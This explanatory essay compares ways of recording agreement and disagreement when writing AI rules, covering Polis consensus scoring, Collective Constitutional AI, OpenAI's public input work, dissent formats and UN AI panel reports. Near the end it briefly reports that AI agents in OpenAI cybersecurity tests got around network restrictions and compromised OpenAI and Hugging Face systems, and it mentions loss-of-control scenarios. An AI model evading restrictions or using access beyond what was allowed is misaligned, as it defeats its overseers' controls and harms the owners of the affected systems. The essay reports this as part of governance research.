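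Such a threshold would leave out the practices with less support. The only practice without majority support was notifying other AI companies before certain actions. About 42% agreed with it, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure. Disagreement was highest over avoiding sudden jumps in capability (16%) and letting companies scrutinise each other (15%). These practices would affect competition between companies or the speed of progress more directly than internal testing would. A list of only the near-unanimous practices would not show this disagreement, but Schuett and colleagues published the ratings for all 50.

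Staff at AI companies agreed with the practices more, on average, than academics or people from civil society. This differs from the account of industry members weakening the European guidelines, but the survey was anonymous and did not commit respondents' employers to anything. GovAI also took some of the practices from what companies were already doing or planning, which made them easier for staff to support. People can also agree on audits but disagree about who should carry them out or whether a company must withdraw a model that fails.

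Schuett and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of the subject, so the survey's percentages do not represent AI researchers in general. The survey was also run only once and is now dated. AI has become far more capable since May 2023, and companies know more about what these practices cost.

A later survey found similar priorities but weaker agreement. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce different kinds of risk. Outside audits before release, risk assessments before release, and sharing reports of safety incidents and security information ranked highest, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that support had fallen. An expert may think that companies should commission audits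 and still doubt that audits would prevent much harm.

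## Public input to AI rules and agreement across opinion groups

AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. A thousand strangers voting online cannot bargain over wording, so the organisers need a formula to turn votes into a list of rules. Some formulas test whether people with different outlooks agree.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis is open-source software for online consultations that became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement used it in 2014 and 2015. Gelauff (2026) explains in *It Takes Three to Converse*, an analysis of 119 Polis consultations, that the organiser supplies some opening statements and participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time. Participants can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.

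Polis participants cannot reply to a statement or edit it. A diplomat who dislikes a sentence can offer to accept a softer one in its place, but a Polis participant can only submit the softer sentence as a new statement, and the original stays open for voting. Any vagueness in the result therefore comes from which statements win, since nobody negotiates the wording.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes alone, without using their age, income or party. It treats each person's votes as a row in a table, finds the two dimensions along which the rows differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a map. It then divides the map into two to five clusters of people who voted alike, so it will split even a public that agrees about nearly everything.

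### Multiplying agreement across groups

Group-aware consensus scores each statement by how well it does in every group. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the formula for a statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group votes "agree". The score runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees, however popular the statement is in the others. A "pass" lowers the score because it is not a vote to agree.

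Suppose 65% of participants are in group A and 35% in group B, and 95% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement. Overall support is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.70, or about 86%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. If about 86% of each group agreed, overall support would be the same but the score would be about 0.744. The formula penalises a statement whose opponents are concentrated in one group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) classes this as a form of bridging, which means favouring content that otherwise divided groups approve of.

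The formula does not include group size, so Group B would lower the score just as much if it contained 5% of the participants instead of 35%. Like a high threshold, the score protects minorities, but it gives extra weight only to those that vote together often enough to form a cluster. Blind users who object to one rule about images but otherwise vote like everyone else would not form a group.

The number of groups matters a great deal. The last column of the table uses 0.723, the effective threshold in the project that Huang and colleagues describe.

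| Opinion groups | Score if 90% of each group agree | Agreement needed in every group to score 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 94% |

Splitting a group in two can never raise the score. At least one of the new groups must agree at or below the old group's rate, and multiplying by the other group's rate, which is at most 1, cannot increase the product. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter whenever the software finds more groups.

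The number of opinion groups can depend on how they are calculated. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups differed in 42 of 112 consultations and was higher in 33 of those. Neither result is necessarily right, but the choice between them could change whether a statement passes.

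### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write a set of principles for a language model. Huang and colleagues believe the result was the first language model trained on principles that the public had written together. The project had five steps:

1. A sample of 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
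2. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that they judged nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.
3. Polis found two opinion groups, and the organisers calculated the group-aware consensus of each statement. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.
4. The organisers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. The last accepted statement set the effective threshold at 0.723.
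5. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as 75 instructions to the model, most of which begin "Choose the response that".

The figure of 95 is the number of ideas the organisers counted in Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it was already using to train Claude. They wanted the public's version to be about as long and dense so that the same training method would work and they could compare the two models fairly. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a rule for the public should need. If Anthropic's document had contained 150 ideas, statements with less agreement would also have passed.

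Since the median score was below the threshold, fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. Many must have scored close to the threshold, where a small error could change the result. Each statement received an average of at most 139 votes, and Polis's two groups split about 65 to 35, so roughly 49 of those votes would have come from the smaller group. If 70% of 49 voters agree, the usual margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With 95% agreement in the larger group, the statement's true score could be between about 0.54 and 0.79.

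Moderation removed far more text than the threshold did, including some that raised real issues. For example, the organisers dropped a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the model's principles would not have enabled it to report anything. Participants had no say in this judgement about feasibility.

Moderators could also remove statements for being controversial, but Gelauff found little sign of this in other Polis consultations. Statements that moderators rejected after people had started voting on them had received more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed statements that people found unclear or uninteresting. The comparison cannot cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted on them.

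### What the score kept and what it dropped

The organisers wrote 21 opening statements and marked eight as potentially controversial, which makes it possible to check how the score affected disputed issues. The final constitution repeats nine of the other 13 in nearly the same words, including rules against threats, racism and endorsing torture, but none of the eight. It does not mention marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech, non-Western perspectives or democracy, all of which appeared in the controversial statements. It does discourage the model from expanding on conspiracy theories, which is close to the remaining controversial statement on that subject.

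Two of the eight directly opposed each other. Under one, AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under the other, it would put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues say both failed for lack of consensus across the opinion groups, and list them separately from statements with little support overall, such as "AI should have emotion". The split between the groups therefore seems to have kept them out more than general unpopularity did. Huang and colleagues published the voting data, so readers can check whether either would have passed under a simple majority.

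Milder statements about the same values did pass. One principle in the public's constitution is to choose the response that most "encourages the common good between humans", and the final principle is to choose the one that most "respects human autonomy". If someone asked a chatbot whether to report a neighbour for watering a lawn during a drought, the two rejected statements would have favoured different answers, but the two adopted principles can support either. The constitution does not rank the two values, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

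This is clear evidence of omission, and of vagueness on the disputed question, but the text as a whole is more mixed. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles, followed by the company's 58. Some of the public's principles give the model almost no guidance, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most worthwhile". Others are quite specific, such as not being led astray by users who claim that the model is in training mode, or not showing users how to harm themselves.

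Anthropic wrote its own list without a public vote, and that list also contains very general principles, so a high threshold cannot be the only cause of general wording. But Anthropic's list has three principles about not appearing to give medical, legal or financial advice. The organisers offered the public a similar rule as an opening statement, and it was not included in the final text.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlap with Anthropic's, but Huang and colleagues found that most of its principles did not come from existing publications. The exception they name is a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Anthropic's list drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and principles from other organisations. Participants who could write their own statements had less reason than diplomats to reuse agreed language.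 The public's constitution also puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

### How much the public really agreed

Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. The scores support this, but Polis tends to produce agreement on any subject. Across the consultations that Gelauff studied, 82% of statements with enough votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

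One reason may be the order in which people see statements. Polis normally shows a statement more often if people have agreed with it. Its formula estimates the rate of agreement as (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2), where *A* is the number of "agree" votes and *S* is the total number of votes. It then multiplies this rate by other factors and squares the result. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted has an estimated rate of 11/12, and one that everyone rejected has a rate of 1/12. If the two are otherwise equal, the popular statement is 11², or 121, times as likely to be shown next. Participants therefore spend most of their time on agreeable statements, and may come to write similar ones.

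The formula also gives extra weight to statements that separate the groups, so Polis surfaces conflict as well. A software error made the order of statements uniformly random between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing consultations from that period with others to measure how much the ordering affects agreement.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process is a kind of majority rule in which the principles most participants chose would govern the model even when it talks to people who rejected them. The test was stricter than "majority rule" suggests, because a score of 0.723 requires at least 72% agreement in each group. But the objection also applies to even stricter tests, since any single set of rules binds some people who voted against it.

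### A model that reflected everyone a little less

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, with otherwise identical training. Huang and colleagues found that the two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model did not favour any political group more than the other model did, but it reflected every group's opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well. They think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. People rarely refuse to answer poll questions, so refusals make a model's answers less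 like those of every group.

If the researchers are right, rules that won support in both groups produced a model that reflected neither group's views on political questions. Many people may want that from a chatbot. The model still gave a direct answer when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked. It explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

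The experiment compares two constitutions that differ in many ways, so it does not isolate the effect of the threshold. Researchers could isolate it by applying different thresholds to the same 275 statements and training a model on each resulting set.

Huang and colleagues mention, but did not try, keeping every statement and using the more popular ones more often in training. The model could then compare answers against a statement scoring 0.90 twice as often as against one scoring 0.45, which the cut-off would exclude. This would avoid a sharp line between 0.72 and 0.73. But a statement that one group entirely rejects scores 0, so it would still have no influence unless the organisers weighted statements by overall support. In that case, the two opposed statements about liberty and the common good would pull the model in different directions from one comparison to the next.

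### OpenAI's survey of answers

OpenAI has asked the public to judge answers instead of rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

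People who agree on a word such as "fair" can still disagree when they rank actual answers. On average, participants agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% gives little information about who disagreed. The average would be the same if everyone accepted 80% of the rankings or if 80% of people accepted all of them and the rest accepted none. The figure also depends on how the AI model interprets the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls underspecified.

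OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into rules. In one, a researcher proposed changes after reading the participants' reasons, and an AI model checked whether those reasons supported the changes. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. A method that maximises average agreement works more like simple majority than like group-aware consensus. If 60% of people want a franker answer and 40% want a more cautious one, changing the answer from cautious to frank raises average agreement from 40% to 60% but leaves a large minority worse off.

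OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Its staff then decided which proposals to adopt. One adopted change made the wording on political content more exact, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or topic, and keeps the ban on manipulating particular people or groups.

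The same summary lists two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular readers, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass political targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The company, not a minority of participants, blocked these proposals, though it disclosed them and gave its reasons. It also had information that participants lacked, since they had judged each answer without considering what would happen if millions of people could request similar ones.

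OpenAI did not ask participants whether they accepted the final wording, but it has continued this work. A follow-up on its alignment blog uses the same prompts but analyses the criteria participants used to judge the answers, and their ratings of those criteria, instead of their rankings. A criterion such as "mentions the risks of mixing these two drugs" is narrower than a principle, so people can disagree about it more precisely. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, that it was still investing in this kind of public input.

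vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation programme, has made more use of disagreement. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how it used Polis to discuss AI regulation and found five opinion groups. With that many groups, a statement that 90% of each supported would score only 0.59. Under vTaiwan's procedure, the organisers take the most divisive statements to a meeting, where people from different groups explain their reasons and then vote again.

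### The Habermas Machine

Polis chooses among sentences that participants have already written. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones and revises them when people object. Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in four stages:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
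2. A language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system puts forward the drafts that do best in a simulated election.
3. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The language model revises the winner in response, and the members choose a final version.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people spent about 20 minutes on questions such as the minimum wage, a universal basic income and climate change. The data cover 1,034 participants, who answered an average of three questions each.

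Tessler and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,700 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. These results suggest that the statements did not succeed just by lacking substance, although readers can find a sentence clear and still interpret it differently.

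To check whether the system simply sided with the majority, the researchers also converted the opinions, criticisms and statements into numbers representing their meaning and measured how close those numbers were. By this measure, successful statements incorporated dissenting views while reflecting the majority's position.

Incorporating a view can mean very different things, however. Suppose four people want chatbots to refuse all questions about drug doses, and a fifth, who cares for a sick parent, objects. The revised statement could add that chatbots "should consider the needs of carers", which commits nobody to anything, or it could give the carer a specific exception by allowing chatbots to repeat the dose printed on a medicine's official leaflet. Both versions would be closer in meaning to the carer's criticism than the original. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask readers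 what each statement permits.

The procedure has no threshold, and no member has a veto. A dissenter can influence the revision by writing a good criticism but can still lose the final vote. The procedure also works on one small group at a time, so a company that wanted rules for millions of users would need a way to combine the statements of many groups.

### Choosing several statements for a divided public

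Polis and the Habermas Machine are both meant to find text that different people can accept. Generative social choice, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead produces a short list of statements that together represent a divided public. It uses a language model to write the statements and voting theory to decide who each one should represent.

Suppose that 100 people have described their views and the list has room for five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. The language model looks for a statement that a group of 20 would rate as highly as possible. The method assigns those 20 people to the statement and then searches again among the remaining 80, repeating until everyone has a statement. If every search finds the best available statement, the list cannot leave out a view that 20 people strongly share while giving all of them something they like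 less. In practice, this guarantee depends on how well the model writes statements and predicts how people would rate ones they have not seen.

The two opposed rules from Anthropic's project illustrate the difference. Suppose 60 people want AI to put the common good first, 40 want it to put individual liberty first, and neither group accepts the other's rule.

| Method | Common good first | Individual liberty first |
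|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Adopted | Rejected |
| Group-aware consensus | Rejected (score 0) | Rejected (score 0) |
| Five representative statements | About three statements | About two statements |

The first two methods produce either a rule or no rule, while the third describes the disagreement. A view that only ten people share isn't guaranteed a place on the list, though a longer list would reduce the number of people needed for that guarantee.

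Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by summaries from a method based on voting theory than by summaries from Polis. But feeling represented by a summary is different from accepting a rule, and a list that contains opposing positions does not settle what a chatbot should do when they conflict.

A company could use such a list to let users choose between several versions of a model. OpenAI has raised the possibility of "multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems." That might work for tone or political opinions, but it would not work for a rule that protects other people, such as a ban on helping to build weapons, because users who chose the permissive version could harm those who chose the strict one.

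## Procedures that keep disagreement visible

A group that cannot agree on a rule can still publish the disagreement. The European expert group did this in a small way when it put its dispute about AGI in a footnote. Procedures for recording disagreement differ in how much they give readers, and four questions help to compare them:

1. Does the disputed issue stay in the published text?
2. Can readers see how many people took each side?
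3. Does the text give each side's reasons?
4. Can someone still act on it?

The European footnote keeps the issue in the text, but it gives only a rough idea of the numbers and no instructions for developers. Few formats pass all four tests, because a full account of a dispute rarely settles what to do about it.

### Looking for the strongest opposing cases

In *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970), the American computer scientist Murray Turoff proposed using a Delphi panel to find the strongest opposing positions, whereas most Delphi organisers hope their panel will agree. Turoff assumed that decision-makers want to see the options and the best evidence for each, and do not want a panel to decide for them.

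Participants in a policy Delphi rate each option on separate scales, usually including desirability and feasibility. The scales have no midpoint, but anyone may decline to judge. Where the ratings diverge, the organisers ask for reasons, then have everyone assess the arguments and rate the options again.

Rating desirability and feasibility on separate scales can show what a dispute is about. Suppose 16 of 20 experts think outside testing of AI models is desirable, but 12 think it is infeasible because there are too few qualified testers. On a single agree-or-disagree scale, the panel might look deeply divided about testing. The two scales show that most members want it, and training more testers might persuade those who think it infeasible.

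Tapio (2003) used a related method, the *Disaggregative Policy Delphi*, to study the future of transport in Finland. Tapio grouped similar expert forecasts and turned each group into a scenario, rather than averaging all the forecasts. An unusual forecast could therefore become its own scenario.

The main danger is false balance. An organiser who looks for the best case on each side may give a lone dissenter as much space as everyone else together. Newspapers have made this mistake with climate science. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined 636 articles from four leading US newspapers and found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it.

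Printing the numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In a series of experiments, Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were split, even though they had seen the same counts. Adding reasons to a vote can therefore give readers a less accurate impression than the vote alone. Organisers might reduce the problem by giving each side space in proportion to its support, but then a small minority may not have room to make its case.

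### Publishing every expert's estimate

When a dispute is about a quantity, experts can state their views as numbers. In an expert elicitation, researchers interview experts one at a time and ask how likely they think various outcomes are. Some studies publish each expert's answers separately, often under a letter or number instead of a name.

Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 climate scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. They asked how likely 4°C of warming by 2100 would be to trigger its collapse. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40%. If the 12 had needed to agree on one sentence, they might have written that a collapse was "possible", which fits both a 5% risk and a 40% risk.

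Individual estimates can also reveal a wider range of opinion than a joint assessment. In *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Aerosol Forcing* (2006), Morgan, Adams and Keith asked 24 scientists how strongly airborne particles from human activity were cooling the climate. The highest best estimate was about eight times the lowest. Several scientists gave much wider uncertainty ranges than the IPCC had suggested in a 2001 summary figure. This fits the worry that consensus narrows the range, but research done after 2001 may explain part of the difference.

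When asked for estimates, experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and a precise-looking number may be only a guess. Estimates also cannot settle whether governments should require outside testing, because the answer depends partly on values.

Interviews can separate the factual part of a dispute over mandatory AI testing from the rest. Interviewers could ask supporters and opponents how many serious AI incidents testing would prevent. If both groups gave similar answers, their disagreement would have to be about something else, such as the cost or whether companies should be free to decide for themselves. More research on how well testing works would then be unlikely to bring them together.

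### Signed dissents

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, ask their expert committees to seek consensus but let a member who still disagrees write a dissent. The Academies then print the dissent with the report.

A 2002 report on fuel economy standards for cars shows how well this can work. The committee estimated that the shift to smaller and lighter cars in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which the standards had partly caused, had probably led to an additional 1,300 to 2,600 deaths on US roads in 1993. It stated in the main text that all but two members accepted this conclusion. In an appendix, the two dissenters, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued that the relationship between weight and safety was too complex to measure with reasonable certainty.

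The majority could keep its estimate instead of replacing it with a phrase such as "may have affected safety". Readers can see the number, how many members rejected it and why. A government can also act on the report, since it shows which view prevailed.

Few people file dissents, because a dissenter has to write a separate text, often at short notice, and oppose colleagues by name. Nobody in the European expert group filed one, even though Thomas Metzinger publicly criticised the loss of the red lines. The absence of dissents therefore shows only that nobody thought it worthwhile to write one.

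The option to dissent can also lead to vaguer text. If a committee badly wants a unanimous report, a member can threaten to dissent unless the others soften a sentence. If they agree, the published report contains neither the original sentence nor the dissent. An anonymous vote avoids some of this pressure, but it leaves out voters' reasons unless the organisers ask for them separately.

### Brackets and chairs' summaries

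Diplomats mark disputed wording in a draft with square brackets. "States [shall] [should] require outside testing" means that some governments want a duty and others want only advice. A week before governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, the draft still contained hundreds of brackets.

Brackets preserve the exact wording in dispute, but they usually don't show who wants which version or why. They are also temporary, so a reader who has only the adopted text cannot see that there was a choice. In the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, for example, the competing options in the draft gave way to the word "elaborate".

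A chair's summary can permanently record disputed text because governments do not have to adopt the summary. In February 2023, Russia and China refused to accept two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in India. The Indian chair published the paragraphs in a summary, with a footnote saying that all other members had agreed to them. In September, the G20's leaders adopted a declaration by consensus that no longer mentioned Russian aggression. But the disputed paragraphs came from an earlier declaration that the leaders had also adopted by consensus, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain the softer wording.

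A group can also adopt a consensus text and record disputed proposals separately. In March 2021, a UN working group on cybersecurity adopted a report by consensus, and its chair wrote a separate summary of proposals that governments had not agreed on. Governments could act on the report and return to the disputed proposals in later talks.

Governments can disown a chair's summary. In August 2023, Iran objected to the chair's summary of a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the chair kept the summary out of the official record. Even a government that raises no objection can later say it never agreed to the text.

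This could become a problem for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has two co-chairs summarise each annual meeting. In 2027, the co-chairs must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings", taking the earlier summaries into account. This gives governments more reason to contest a sentence in a summary, because it could become the starting point for a negotiation.

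Summaries also tend to focus on common ground. The organisers of the 2026 meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A list of areas of "emerging convergence", such as the one the co-chairs published, has no obvious place for this difference.

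### The same vote in different formats

Suppose 20 people writing AI principles vote on whether governments should require outside testing of the most capable models. Thirteen strongly support the proposal, four are neutral and three oppose it. A 90% threshold requires 18 votes, so the proposal fails.

Someone then suggests "Developers should test their models appropriately". The 13 supporters, the four neutral members and two of the three opponents accept it, so it passes with 95% of the vote. Because "appropriately" is undefined, a company could claim to comply after testing its own models for an afternoon.

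The table shows what readers would learn from each format. The last two rows assume that a simple majority can adopt a recommendation.

| Format | What readers see | Issue kept? | Numbers? | Reasons? | Guides action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold, original proposal | Nothing about outside testing | No | No | No | No |
| 90% threshold, softer version | "Developers should test their models appropriately" | No | Only for the softer version | No | Barely |
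| Two-step medical rule | "We suggest that governments require outside testing" | Yes | If the panel prints the vote | If the panel adds them | Yes, as weak advice |
| Policy Delphi | Several options, with ratings and arguments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by setting out choices |
| Bracketed draft | "Governments [should] [may] require outside testing" | Until adoption | No | No | No |
| Chair's summary | "Many members supported mandatory testing, while some had concerns" | Yes | No | Sometimes | A little |
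| Recommendation with signed dissents | "Governments should require outside testing", followed by any dissents | Yes | Only the number who sign | Yes, if anyone signs | Yes |
| Dissent record with votes and reasons | "Governments should require outside testing (13 for, 4 neutral, 3 against)", followed by both sides' reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The medical rule is the one the Surviving Sepsis Campaign used. A proposal passes the first step if at least half the members are in favour and fewer than 20% are against. This proposal passes, with 65% in favour and 15% against, but the recommendation is weak because a strong one needs 70% in favour.

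A single neutral member could change this result. Joining the supporters would bring them to 70% and make the recommendation strong, while joining the opponents would bring them to 20% and prevent any recommendation. A reader who saw only the labels could easily think that the panels behind these outcomes disagreed about something fundamental. Printing the vote beside each label would show that they differed by one person's vote.

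Excluding the neutral votes, as German guideline panels do with abstentions, would raise support from 65% to 81%. A dissent record lists the supporting, neutral and opposing votes, so readers can calculate either figure.

The strongest argument against printing the vote is that doing so may weaken the recommendation. A government that does not want to require testing can quote the three opponents, and Koehler's experiments suggest that their reasons may carry more weight with readers than their number warrants. But the softer version gives that government even more freedom, since it can do nothing and still say it follows the principle.

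### The UN scientific panel's first report

On 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on the opportunities and risks of AI. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so governments could not object to individual sentences as they do at the IPCC.

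The panel describes its task as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". But in its resolution, the General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse research, and mentioned neither consensus nor disagreement.

The resolution also contains no rule for deciding what goes into the report. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so this is a plausible example of a disputed issue disappearing from an AI text, although Oweke does not say that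 a different voting rule would have kept the issue in.

The panel had to devise its own procedures and has not explained how it settles disagreements. Its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer adds that this agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. The report records no votes, minority statements or named dissenters.

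#### How many disagreements it states

In a main text of about 40 pages, the panel says outright that experts disagree in only two places.

The passage on economic growth is more detailed. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years. In others, economic output is 5% to 7% higher after a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel attributes the spread partly to different assumptions about how quickly companies will adopt AI and how easily it can replace other inputs.

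The passage draws on a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. Because the organisers kept the individual answers, they could look for the source of the disagreement. They found that most of it was among people who assumed the same speed of AI progress but differed, mainly, about how labour markets would respond.

Even here, the views are hard to compare. The main text gives 1.2% a year as the survey's median for AI's contribution to US productivity growth, but the footnote describes the same figure as total productivity growth. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution must be less than 1.2% unless AI accounts for all the growth.

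The other disagreement is about elections. The panel describes fake recordings of politicians and a disputed case of a platform promoting one candidate, then writes that "some experts" associate recent examples with AI-enabled interference while others contest this. It does not say how many experts hold each view, who they are or why they disagree.

Another passage lists seven areas where evidence is uneven or insufficient, including jobs, the environment and the effectiveness of AI regulation. The list is useful, but as with a weak medical recommendation, readers cannot tell whether the members were all unsure or firmly disagreed.

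The panel sometimes gives one interpretation of evidence that others might read differently. One study found that employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the US figure covers only young people in particular jobs, so the gap may be partly because the studies measured different things.

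#### Was the disagreement smoothed over?

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for presenting "a smoothed broad consensus". They asked it to explain what level of support counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also wanted it to present the competing views, and the basis for each, where members disagree.

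The criticism is fair, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much disagreement the procedure hid. The members may have agreed on most of the text. They also had little time to write careful accounts of both sides, since they had only about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Successive drafts or a private vote on each main finding would help distinguish these explanations.

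The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows as people give them more autonomy, but did not mention that experts disagree about how far this could go. The panel was more open about this major dispute in its next publication, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from September 2026. The brief examines how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, the brief says that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists.

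This sentence keeps the issue in the text but doesn't indicate how many experts are on each side. Tucker and two co-authors of the July article also objected that the "presumed neutral position" helped justify concern about the models. They thought the companies' legal liability was reason enough to act, without relying on a disputed claim about catastrophe. Their objection shows that a panel can describe both sides of a dispute fairly and still face criticism for choosing that dispute over another.

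The panel reduces the room for disagreement by not recommending policies. The brief sets out approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Leaving them out may protect its credibility, but a list of options gives governments less guidance than a recommendation with a vote beside it. The panel could still vote on factual findings, and its first comprehensive report, due in 2027, would be a good place to start.

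### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a similar assessment with a longer history. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 contributors to the 2026 report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

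Two of the disagreements in the report are about jobs and loss of control. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. Some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe.

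These passages are more informative than a statement that "views differ" because they state the main positions, but they do not show how many contributors hold each one. "Some" and "others" could describe 50 people on each side, or 95 on one side and five on the other.

The organisers could fix this with little effort. They already have a list of contributors, and could ask each one to estimate the probability of a few outcomes and rate the main findings anonymously. Publishing every answer would add an expert elicitation to the ordinary report. The contributors are not a random sample of AI researchers, so the results would describe only the views of the people who wrote the report, but readers don't currently have that information.

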